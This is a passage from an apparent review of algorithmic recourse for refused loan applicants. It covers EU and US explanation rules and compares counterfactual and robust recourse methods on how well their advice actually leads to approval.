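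The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, Article 18(9) requires it to tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result. This notice matters because a person who doesn't know that a model was involved is unlikely to ask about it.

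The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 through each member state's national law, and no court has yet had time to decide how much detail a "comprehensible" explanation needs. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the obvious model, since the GDPR and the directive both refer to the logic of the processing. Unlike the GDPR, the directive also lets applicants have the decision reviewed without having to show that the process was fully automated.

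Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies to systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. A person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already gives her the same right. A loan applicant will probably rely mostly on the directive. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejected partly because of a model's ranking has more to gain from Article 86, because the GDPR may not help her.

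It is less certain when people can start using Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the central rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, and Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026. The Commission's proposal did not name Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Commission wanted to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The most natural reading is that people can't rely on Article 86 until those rules apply, although a lawyer could argue that the right already exists.

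### Enforcement in 2026

Two decisions by the Italian data-protection authority on 7 October 2026 show how little a refused applicant may learn in practice. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes the case. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied through her employer for a loan from Deutsche Bank, which refused. She complained that the bank had entered her existing debts and net income in a shared system where Poste staff could read them.

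The bank said that applicants in this arrangement receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit assessment. The bank could use a notes field to tell Poste why it had refused an application, so that Poste could explain the decision. If the applicant's complaint was accurate, her colleagues could read details of the refusal that the bank never sent to her directly.

The authority fined Poste 48,000 euros and the bank 33,000 euros because their privacy notices did not name each company as a recipient of her data. It did not find that anyone had automated the decision, nor did it consider whether she had received adequate reasons for the refusal. Contestability points out that the fuller notices would at least help the next applicant send her request to the company that made the decision.

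The fine against Uber is much larger, at 825 million euros according to Rijo, who connects it with automated decisions under Article 22. A fine that large gives companies a strong reason to check whether they may automate a decision at all and whether a person can review it. It offers less guidance on what a refusal letter should contain, because that question falls mainly under Article 15.

Courts have done more to enforce explanations themselves. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the standard. That is quick compared with CK's case, but the person still had to go to court.

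### What the rules leave open

All these rules concern decisions the organisation has already made. Regulation B requires lenders to give the true reasons for a refusal, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. None of them clearly requires a lender to tell an applicant what she could do to get approved, let alone to make sure that the advice works.

The American rule is the furthest from such a duty, since the lender doesn't even have to describe how a feature counted against the applicant. Colorado's draft comes closer when a single fixed limit caused the refusal, as with the $75,000 income limit. But when a score combines several features, the decision-maker would only have to name the main ones and, outside ordinary credit refusals, disclose the score. It wouldn't have to disclose the score required for approval, so an applicant could learn that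 she scored 4.8 but not that she needed 8.

European law at least points towards information the applicant in the example could act on, because the Court accepted that an explanation might describe how different data would change the result. But the Court didn't say that the person had to be able to make that change. The applicant has been in her job for two years, and a lender could accurately tell her, "If you had been in your present job for 8.4 years, we would have approved the loan." She could object that one feature is too little to make the procedure intelligible, but not that the law entitled her to a more practical suggestion.

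The rules also don't set how long a correct statement must remain useful. Suppose the lender tells her that utilisation of 48 percent would have been enough, and she pays 1,600 euros off her card debt. Meanwhile, the lender raises its cut-off from 8 to 9, so when she reapplies and scores 8, it refuses her again. She might have a claim under contract law or the law on misleading statements if the lender had promised to approve her. But if it only described its earlier decision, the explanation was accurate when she received it, and the lender has probably complied with every rule in the table.

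## Finding a change the person can make

A lender that chooses to tell an applicant how she could get approved must first find a change that would work. For the four-feature formula in the example, the lender can do this by hand. For a model with hundreds of features, a computer has to search through altered versions of the applicant's data, and someone must first define which versions count as close to her current data and which she could actually achieve.

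### The nearest version the lender would approve

Wachter and colleagues express the search as one quantity to make as small as possible. Let x be the applicant's present features, x′ an altered version of them, f(x′) the score the model gives that version, and y′ the score she needs. The computer looks for the x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the required score of 8. The applicant is 3.2 points short, so the squared gap is 10.24 with her present features and zero when an altered version of them scores exactly 8. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered features and her real ones, which grows with every change. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the distance.

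Changes in euros and percentages can't be added directly to get a distance, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread and then add up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation. To calculate it, they find the feature's middle value among all applicants, measure how far each applicant is from that value, and take the middle one of those distances. A few very rich applicants therefore make little difference to the result. Suppose the spreads are 800 euros for income, 20 percentage points for card utilisation, 3 years for time in the job and 1 for credit applications.

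| Feature changed alone | Value needed | Size of change | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 48 percent | 32 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Monthly income | 4,000 euros | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 |
| Years in present job | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Credit applications | None is low enough (zero gives 7.8) | – | 1 | – |

The nearest change is to utilisation, and the search approaches it gradually. With λ at 0.1, the lowest total is at a utilisation of 73 percent and a score of 5.5, because reducing utilisation further would add more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. With λ at 1, utilisation falls to 50.5 percent and the score rises to 7.75. With λ at 10, they reach 48.25 percent and 7.975. The computer keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. The applicant could still be refused at that point, because at 48.25 percent she would fall 0.025 points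 short, so the lender has to round the utilisation figure down before it writes to her.

The advice also depends on the spreads, which describe other people. If this lender's applicants had more similar card habits, with a spread of 10 points instead of 20, the distance for utilisation would be 3.2 and income would be nearest at 2.0. The advice would then be to earn 1,600 euros more every month instead of repaying 1,600 euros once, even though neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

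How the changes are added up also matters, because squaring each one first favours many small changes over a single large one. By squared distance, the applicant's nearest approval has an income of 2,820 euros, utilisation of 67 percent, 3.47 years in the job and 2.67 credit applications. She would have to change all four at once, and the last figure is impossible because applications come in whole numbers. Wachter and colleagues prefer the plain sum because it tends to leave most features unchanged.

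They show how much this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared distance and no adjustment for spread, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the plain sum and the adjustment, the student would have needed an exam score of 34.9, and the grade average would have stayed at 2.7.

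The first search also returned values such as 0.3 and −1 for race, because the dataset codes white students as 0 and black students as 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. For the black students in their example, every result then changed their race to white, which is useful evidence of bias but not a change a student can make.

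### Limiting the search to permitted changes

Ustun and colleagues exclude such results before the search begins. They look for an action a, which is a list of changes to the person's features:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions permitted for someone with features x. It can hold race and age fixed, allow education to rise but not fall, and restrict the number of credit cards to whole numbers. Every answer must now lead to approval, so one that falls just short no longer counts.

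To solve this, they give each feature a grid of permitted values and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver, a program that finds the best choice among whole-number options without trying each one. In their tests on linear models, which add up points as the example formula does, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. It returns either the easiest permitted action or a proof that none exists. Wachter and colleagues' search can't supply that proof, because it may miss an action that exists.

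The proof is simple for a linear model. Suppose the lender also deducted 10 points from anyone who had ever defaulted on a loan, and the applicant had done so. Suppose that within a year she could at best clear her card debt, make no further credit applications, get a raise of 500 euros a month and complete a third year in her job. With all four changes she would score 7.3. Because the formula adds up points and each value is the best one permitted, no other permitted combination can score higher, so none can reach 8.

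Ustun and colleagues found a feature of this kind in a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained nine versions of a model, using a setting that pushes it to use fewer features. The versions made almost the same number of mistakes, but those with fewer features left some people without recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting.

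Setting the limits requires judgement. If income has no upper limit, almost everyone technically has recourse, including someone who would need to go from 50,000 dollars a year to a million. Ustun and colleagues therefore set loose limits and use a difficulty score, which they call cost, to identify absurd cases. They base the score on percentiles, meaning a person's rank among all applicants, and one of their measures treats progress as harder near the top. Someone who moves from the 90th to the 95th percentile overtakes half of the people still ahead, while someone who moves from the 50th to the 55th overtakes only a tenth, so the first move scores about 6.6 times as high.

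### Several options, and realistic ones

No formula can determine which change suits a person best, so a lender could offer several. Wachter and colleagues start their search from different random points, partly because a search can get stuck near a poor solution, and they suggest keeping the different results as a set. Ustun and colleagues use a more systematic method. Their solver finds the easiest action, excludes the combination of features it changes, and searches again. In their credit-card data, one refused customer could have been approved by raising her latest payment from $0 to $790, or by having a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one.

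Changes that are each permitted can also combine to describe a person who hardly exists. For example, perhaps few people who earn 4,000 euros a month use 80 percent of a small card limit and apply for credit three times in six months. Wachter and colleagues compare their method with research on image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it, but the changed picture is unlike any real photograph. They conclude that a counterfactual has to describe a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one.

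Some newer methods therefore search near the records of real people whom the model approves. Others first train a network to compress and rebuild applicants' profiles, then search among the profiles it can rebuild. Both approaches depend on whose records the lender holds. If the lender has few records of people like the applicant, perhaps because she is self-employed or new to the country, the search may miss a change she could easily make.

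### How current methods compare

In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) ran 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, with up to 50 refused people in each test, and concluded that no method is best overall. The results below are for a neural network trained on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. Lower numbers are better in every column except the first.

| Method | Share of people for whom it finds an approval | Inputs changed | Distance from the person | Distance from real people | Seconds for the whole group |
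|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| CoGS (aims for few changes) | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| FACE (moves towards real records) | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| CFVAE (rebuilds profiles) | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| DiCE (produces varied options) | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |

CFVAE finds changes that would get every person approved, and its results look the most like real people. But it changes about 12 of a person's 20 inputs, and its results are twelve times as far from the person who asked as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. CoGS seems the most promising of the five for a letter to a customer, because it usually changes one or two inputs and takes a second or two to run.

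The older search works less well on some types of model. It found a change that would lead to approval for everyone when the model was linear, but for only 70 percent of people when it was a neural network. The success rates of other methods fell further, and on another dataset one called LARR dropped from 100 percent to zero. A method tested only on simple formulas may therefore fail on the models that lenders use. Wachter and colleagues' search also needs a model whose score changes smoothly, which rules out the decision trees common in credit scoring.

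In a separate test, four methods were each used to generate up to five options per person. With the neural network, DiCE's options differed from one another about four times as much as those of a method called Diverse Dist., but they were also almost five times as far from the person's original data. A more varied set of options can therefore consist largely of changes that are harder to make. DiCE also took more than seven minutes, while Diverse Dist. took about one second.

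High success rates in this benchmark don't guarantee that anyone could follow the advice. In COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Ahmed and colleagues treat criminal history as changeable, although a person can't remove past convictions through effort. The 27 methods also don't include Ustun and colleagues' solver, so the comparison gives little idea of how far success rates would fall under strict limits.

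### People for whom no change works

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) studied those limits in *Prediction without Preclusion*. They call it "preclusion" when a model refuses a person whatever she does. In their invented example, the most accurate possible model refuses everyone who is at least 60 and has applied before. Nobody can become younger or undo an earlier application, so none of the 42 people in this group can get approved, although 15 of them would have repaid.

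Such a mistake can persist because a lender only learns whether people repay by lending to them. If it always refuses the same group, it never finds out that some of them would have repaid.

For models more complicated than a sum of points, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of features that a person could reach and run the model on each. If none leads to approval, the person has no recourse. Making the list is difficult because many limits link several features. Someone who becomes unemployed must also have zero working hours, and someone whose account history grows by two years must also get two years older. The list grows very quickly with the number of features, so they split the features into groups that can change independently. The method covers only features with discrete values, such as whole numbers or income bands.

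In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) used the same approach to sort refused applicants by what they would need to do. The table covers three public credit datasets. Logistic regression adds up points, as the example formula does. Random forest and XGBoost models each combine many decision trees.

| Dataset | Model | One feature is enough | Several must change | Nothing works |
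|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
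| | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

The share of refused applicants without recourse ranges from almost none to more than half, and no type of model consistently has a lower share. The share can vary even within one type. Kothari and colleagues also trained XGBoost on the home-equity data, and their model left 22.3 percent of refused applicants without recourse, compared with 53.1 percent here. The most likely explanation is that the two teams tuned the model differently.

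A lender can often reduce preclusion without making worse predictions. Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model was about as accurate as their random forest but left fewer people without recourse than the random forest's 31.3 percent. But a lender has to check for the problem to find it. These checks include only limits that apply to everyone, such as the fact that people can't get younger, so in practice the share of people without recourse must be higher.

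Common software handles these cases badly. When Kothari and colleagues ran DiCE on the home-equity data with XGBoost, it recommended an impossible change to 42.1 percent of the refused applicants. For another 21.1 percent, it found no change, although a permitted one existed. Ustun and colleagues' solver also gave impossible advice to 41.1 percent of the people refused by the logistic regression, because it couldn't enforce limits that link several features. When it enforced only simple limits, about 99 percent of people appeared to have recourse.

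An impossible recommendation does more harm than no recommendation, because the lender can tell when the software finds nothing but may put an impossible recommendation straight into a letter. About 27 percent of applicants received a recommendation that changed five or more features at once, and few loan staff would spot a contradiction in a list that long.

### Which single features would help

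The three-way split in the table shows why reason codes often fail as advice. A letter that lists features separately can lead to approval only if changing one of them is enough. In the home-equity data with logistic regression, no single change is enough for 59 percent of refused applicants, whichever reasons the letter gives.

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to a feature that would reverse the decision. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been refused. She would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always reverse the decision, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

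In the running example, card utilisation can take 100 whole-number values other than the present 80 percent. The lender would approve her at 49 of them, from 0 to 48, so utilisation scores 0.49. The number of credit applications scores 0. The score for income depends on the range considered. In steps of 100 euros up to 5,000 euros a month, 11 of 50 possible changes work, which gives 0.22. With an upper limit of 10,000 euros, 61 of 100 work, which gives 0.61 and puts income above utilisation.

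The ranking therefore depends on the choice of limits, much as the nearest counterfactual depends on the choice of distance. It also treats every change as equally likely, even though people with card debt would not try to get approved by borrowing more. A score of zero is more reliable, provided the limits are loose. It shows that changing that feature alone would not get the person approved, so a lender could use it to avoid recommending changes that would not help.

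Explanations often appear to point people to changes that would not reverse the decision on their own. Cheon and colleagues compared their scores with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for calculating feature attributions, with each method limited to listing four features. On the home-equity data with logistic regression, 77.3 percent of SHAP's lists and 92.7 percent of LIME's contained no feature that would have reversed the decision by itself. Removing the features that nobody can change lowered SHAP's figure only to 70.3 percent.

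This result is only partly due to SHAP, because no list could have helped the 59 percent for whom a single change was never enough. Of the other 41 percent, slightly more than half received a list with at least one useful feature. On the German data, none of SHAP's lists included a useful feature, although 74.2 percent of the refused applicants had one.

Even a useful feature can mislead if the letter doesn't say which way to change it and by how much. One applicant in the Give Me Some Credit data used 99 percent of her available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved her if she had used less than 50.4 percent, or between 65.1 and 67.7 percent. Cutting her use to 66 percent would have got her the loan, but cutting it further to 55 percent would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100 dollars, could only have succeeded by earning at least 581 dollars less. No honest adviser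 would recommend that, and it suggests a fault in the model that the lender should repair.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders use responsiveness scores instead of SHAP to comply with the law, and give no explanation to people who can't change the outcome by changing a single feature. Regulation B probably wouldn't allow an American lender to do this. Responsive features would fit better in a second list, after the reasons for the decision and under a different heading.

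### What the calculation assumes about her life

Barocas and colleagues list several assumptions that make this kind of advice look simpler than it is. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. An applicant who is told she needs an income of 4,000 euros still has to work out whether to ask for a raise, take a second job or change employers. Changing employers would also reset her time in the job to zero.

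One action can also change several features in her favour. If the applicant waits six months without applying for credit, her three applications drop out of the count and her time in the job rises to 2.5 years. Her score is then 8.05 and the lender approves her. This is the furthest option by the distance measure, at about 3.2, even though she only has to wait. Waiting might be useless if she needs the loan now, which is why Beretta argues for including time in the measure of how hard a change is.

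Another assumption is that the spread of a feature among other applicants shows how hard that feature is for this person to change. Halving the spread of utilisation from 20 to 10 had the same effect on the calculation as if she had reported that repaying debt was twice as hard for her as for others, even though the spread has nothing to do with her own circumstances.

Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that changing a feature affects only the decision at hand. If the applicant uses all her savings to pay down her card debt, she may get the loan but be unable to pay for a car repair. They also point out that many decisions are not a simple yes or no. The lender might approve her at a score of 8 but charge a much higher interest rate than at 10, and the search stops at 8 because that is enough for approval.

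Fixing these problems creates others. A lender would need to know about her health, family and savings to recommend a change that suits her life, so respecting her autonomy would require it to pry or to decide for her. Giving her many options instead would reveal more of the model. The three single changes in the first table would let her work out that 1,000 euros of monthly income counts as much as 20 points of utilisation or four years in a job.

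*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer to the first difficulty. It proposes asking people, before the search, which features they can't change and how hard the others are to change. The computer then excludes the features they can't change and weights each change to the others by its difficulty. The applicant could rule out a higher income without telling the lender that she cares for a sick parent.

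They tested this on artificial loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan length and loan size. Since they had no record of real people's limits, they generated limits at random. They compared an exact search, which accepts only results at least as typical of the data as the person's current profile, with a faster neural network that favours typical results but doesn't require them.

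| Features the person can change | Exact search finds an approval | Neural network finds an approval | Network's results that are realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Someone who can't raise her income gains nothing from advice to raise it, so keeping quiet about that limit wouldn't help her. The exact search only shows that she had few options to begin with. The neural network looks more successful because it recommends profiles that rarely occur. Milder preferences caused less trouble but gave less protection, and the network still sometimes recommended changing the feature people had rated hardest to change.

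Beretta goes further and leaves the search to the person. In his Feature Space Navigator, she adjusts the features herself and sees how the decision changes, with no built-in limits or formula for effort. But the tool doesn't prove that a solution exists, and if several features interact, she could spend a long time looking for one. Combining the tool with a solver seems sensible. The solver could first establish that some permitted change works, and she could then explore from there.

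### Unequal costs of recourse

Two groups can have the same approval rate even though refused members of one have to do much more to get approved. Ustun and colleagues showed this with the Give Me Some Credit data. They trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35, as might happen if a lender had few young customers. They set both models to approve a tenth of applicants.

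They then measured how much each refused person would have to change to be approved. The median young adult had to move at least 14 percentiles in some feature under the first model and at least 66 under the second. The gap was smaller in other age groups. Someone who has to overtake two thirds of all applicants in income or savings has recourse only in a technical sense, and counting how many people had some way to get approved would miss this.

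Leaving a sensitive feature out of a model doesn't ensure that recourse is equally difficult for different groups. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data without gender, then compared men and women with similar predicted risk and the same actual repayment behaviour. The difficulty of recourse still differed, presumably because the men and women differed in features the model did use, such as the size of the loan they requested. The result shows that such gaps can arise, but the dataset contains only 1,000 people, so it is weak evidence of how common they are among real lenders.

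Advice can also be harder for one group to follow because of limits on what its members can change. Budde and colleagues found that differences between groups in how much effort recommendations took, and how realistic they were, could appear once they considered what each person could change. They also cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's concern that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often and have the least time, money and energy for it. Suppose a lender finds that refused men and women both need to earn 500 euros more on average. If more of the women can't work longer hours because they look after children, a smaller share of them can follow the advice, but the average won't show this.

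## Checking that the change will bring approval

A lender may refuse an applicant again even though she followed its advice exactly. Researchers call a recommended change valid if making it reverses the decision. Most search methods check this by entering the altered features into the current model, but passing that test does not guarantee approval when she reapplies. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists the assumptions behind such methods: the world works in a known way and stays the same, the model stays the same, and nothing changes except through the actions of the person seeking recourse.

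### Side effects

Suppose the applicant in the example learns that an income of 4,000 euros a month would have got her the loan. She finds a job that pays 4,000, applies again and expects to score 8. But changing jobs has reset her time in the job from two years to zero, which lowers her score by one point to 7, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed a new job that paid 4,500 euros to get approved.

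The lender's statement was true of a version of her with the higher income and two years in the same job, but she needed to know what would happen if she acted. To predict that, the lender needs a causal model, which describes which features affect which others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes searching for the easiest intervention instead of the nearest counterfactual. An intervention sets one or more features to new values and then recalculates every feature that depends on them.

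In their example, a person earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. A counterfactual explanation would recommend a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The savings rule predicts a balance of $22,500. The person has $2,500 more than that, which the model attributes to personal circumstances and keeps fixed.
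2. The model raises the salary to $85,000.
3. It recalculates the balance as 30 percent of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000. Five times that, plus the salary, is exactly $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also increases the person's savings. Side effects can also work against the person. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant whose income exceeds it by 0.5. If her spending stayed the same, a raise of 0.5 would be enough. If she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, and if she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

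Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a counterfactual works as a set of instructions only if the features it changes affect no others. They also compared advice taken directly from counterfactuals with advice from a causal method for 50 refused applicants in the German credit data. The counterfactual advice required 39 percent more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less.

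The direction of this result was certain in advance, because if the causal model is right, the easiest intervention can't be harder than the counterfactual advice. The researchers themselves fitted the model's equations to the data and then used the model to judge both kinds of advice. The percentages show how much effort a correct causal model might save people, but not whether this one was correct.

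In practice, hardly anyone knows the true causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong model can produce advice that doesn't work. One of the two alternatives it proposes is to estimate an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant. This requires less knowledge, but the effect on her may differ from the average.

A lender can catch the worst cases without a full causal model. It can list the obvious consequences of each action, enter all the features the applicant would have afterwards, and calculate the new score. This would have exposed the problem with the new job. It would also show that if she borrowed elsewhere to pay down her card, she would reach 48 percent utilisation but still score only 7.0, because the loan adds a credit application.

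### What changes while she waits

The applicant's easiest option may be to make no new credit applications for six months, which would bring her score to 8.05. A method that treats features as static misses this option because waiting is not a change to any one feature. Karimi and colleagues separate features a person can act on from those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score. Her number of recent applications is similar, since she can't delete an application but it will eventually stop counting as recent. A method that sorts features only into changeable and fixed would either recommend cutting that number to zero immediately or rule out changing it.

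Time can also make other advice unnecessary. If she can save 200 euros a month, she would need eight months to repay the 1,600 euros that would bring her utilisation down to 48 percent. But the lender would approve her after six months even if she repaid none of the card debt.

But conditions can worsen while she works on the change. Prices might rise faster than her pay, so that her card balance creeps up again. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) keep the model fixed and prove that advice which is best today can stop being best if people's circumstances follow a trend. For any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually use it up.

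De Toni and colleagues point out that fresh advice, given when she returns, would also take time to carry out and could become outdated in the same way. Their method instead forecasts the range of situations she might be in at a chosen future date, then searches for an action that works across that range.

They tested it on simulated people based on three datasets, to which they added trends and seasonal swings. The methods could learn from the data up to time step 50. The table shows how often following the advice led to approval, or to the favourable prediction in the case of COMPAS. The rival figure at each step is the best result from six versions of methods that ignore time. This favours the rival methods, because a lender couldn't know in advance which version would do best.

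| Dataset | Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Best rival | 92% | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| | Time-aware | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |
| Adult (income) | Best rival | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| | Time-aware | 98% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Best rival | 100% | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| | Time-aware | 100% | 100% | 99% | 78% |

Forecasting helped a lot on the loan data, although the 72 percent figure varied widely between runs. It made little difference on Adult. On COMPAS, the method had fallen behind the others by step 100 because it underestimated the trend, but with a perfect forecast it would have beaten them there as well. A larger margin was no substitute for forecasting. On COMPAS, one rival method did worse at every step with the larger of two margins.

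Even without a trend, an applicant's circumstances will have changed slightly by the time she reapplies. Plečko and colleagues compare her to a student who fails an exam, attends office hours as advised and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is much the same, but sleep and stress may differ. Similarly, an applicant might follow all the advice but reapply in a month when she has put a car repair on her credit card. To estimate how much this matters, researchers need records of the same people before and after they acted on advice.

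De Toni and colleagues couldn't test their method on real reapplications because banks rarely share those records. A lender could run a simpler test on its own files by counting how many applicants who followed its advice were then approved. Beretta adds that ignoring time risks widening inequality, so the lender should also compare how long people in different groups take to follow the advice.

### When the lender changes its model

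Suppose the applicant makes the suggested change, but the lender raises its cut-off from 8 to 8.5 in the meantime. Waiting six months would bring her score to 8.05, and paying her card down to 48 percent of its limit would bring it to 8.0, so neither would get her the loan. She would have to pay the card down to 43 percent, which means repaying 1,850 euros instead of 1,600. If she only waited, she would need about 17 months instead of six.

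Lenders also retrain their models on new data, which can alter the points for every feature. Methods for robust recourse add a safety margin to the advice. In place of one model, they consider a set of models that the lender might be using by the time the person returns:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to Pr(a model drawn from the set approves x′) ≥ p

As before, d is the distance between the person's present features and the altered ones, and p is the required chance of success. Suppose the lender expects a 60 percent chance of keeping its cut-off at 8, a 30 percent chance of raising it to 8.5, and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 9. The applicant could then decide how much more to change for a higher chance of approval.

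| Card utilisation | She repays | Chance that it will be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 48 percent | 1,600 euros | 60% |
| 43 percent | 1,850 euros | 90% |
| 38 percent | 2,100 euros | 100% |

Combining changes can make the margin much cheaper to achieve. If she waits six months and repays 225 euros, she reaches 8.5. For someone who doesn't need the money soon, this is better than any option in the table.

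The methods differ mainly in which future models they prepare for. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a collection of plausible models and lets the lender set the lowest acceptable average probability of approval across them. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for model changes up to a stated size, which is useful only if real changes stay within that size.

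In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated advice with six robust methods and two ordinary ones, then tested the same advice on 1,000 changed models for each of four datasets. The changes included small random shifts in a network's internal settings, retraining on resampled data and replacing the network with one of a different shape. The small shifts changed about 1 percent of the model's predictions, while retraining changed about 5 percent.

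One method, APΔS, is designed for small shifts. On a breast cancer dataset, 94 percent of its recommendations stayed valid after such shifts, but only 11 percent did when the researchers retrained the same network from a different random starting point. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, however, an average of 95 percent stayed valid across all eight kinds of change. The most reliable method, RobX, kept at least 99.4 percent of its recommendations valid on every dataset and under every kind of change.

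RobX also required the largest changes from people. On HELOC, its stricter setting required changes 43 percent larger than its milder one and gave no more protection. A lender that picks the largest margin may therefore make applicants do extra work without protecting them any better. The tests used only small neural networks, and none of the eight changes tested was a stricter cut-off, which is the change that leads to the applicant's refusal in the example.

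Margins can also burden some groups more than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) prove in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that, for sufficiently flexible models, advice becomes more robust only as it moves people towards regions where approved records dominate. Those regions mostly reflect how the majority behaves. An applicant with an unusual but sound financial history may have to make her finances look more conventional, because models disagree about people like her.

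One study covered 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. In most settings, advice that survived model updates more often also came with a larger gap between groups in social burden, a measure that combines how often a group is refused with how much its refused members must change. The gap sometimes kept growing after the advice had become as reliable as it could get.

### When places are limited

The cut-off may rise because other people took the same advice. Suppose the lender has money for 100 loans a month, and the hundredth-best applicant scored 8. The lender tells 60 refused people how to reach 8, and all of them do. The next month they compete with 100 new applicants who score as well as the 100 who got loans. There are now 160 people at or above 8 for 100 loans, and the 60 who followed the advice are at the bottom of the list with exactly 8, so nearly all of them are refused again.

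How far this applies to loans depends on the lender. A lender that can borrow more money may approve everyone above its cut-off, while an employer with two vacancies or a university with a fixed intake has to turn people away.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) measured the effect using four real and two artificial datasets. In the standard set-up, the decision-maker accepts the top 40 percent, advises refused people who can reach a target with limited effort, and then selects the top 40 percent again. People accepted the first time have to compete again. Following advice to reach the old cut-off took effort and hardly improved people's chances compared with doing nothing.

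Higher targets worked better. One common target for everyone usually required the least effort for the success achieved at low and moderate success rates, while personal targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort. In one test on income data, personal targets got 51 percent of refused people accepted at an average effort of 1.11, and a common target got about the same share accepted at an average effort of 0.61.

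Advice doesn't create more places, so the number of places limits how many refused people can succeed. If there are places for 40 percent of people, at most two thirds of the refused 60 percent can succeed, and only if everyone accepted the first time loses their place. The advice can also favour one group. On the Adult data, Jabbari's method gave advice to 84 percent of the eligible men and 67 percent of the eligible women, and raised acceptance by 23 percentage points among refused men and 11 among refused women.

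The method can also give some people no advice. In one artificial dataset, advising every eligible person more than doubled the effort wasted on failed attempts, while the success rate rose only from 13.9 to 14.4 percent. Giving no advice saves people effort, but it also makes the choice for them. A decision-maker could instead tell them their chances and let them decide whether to try.

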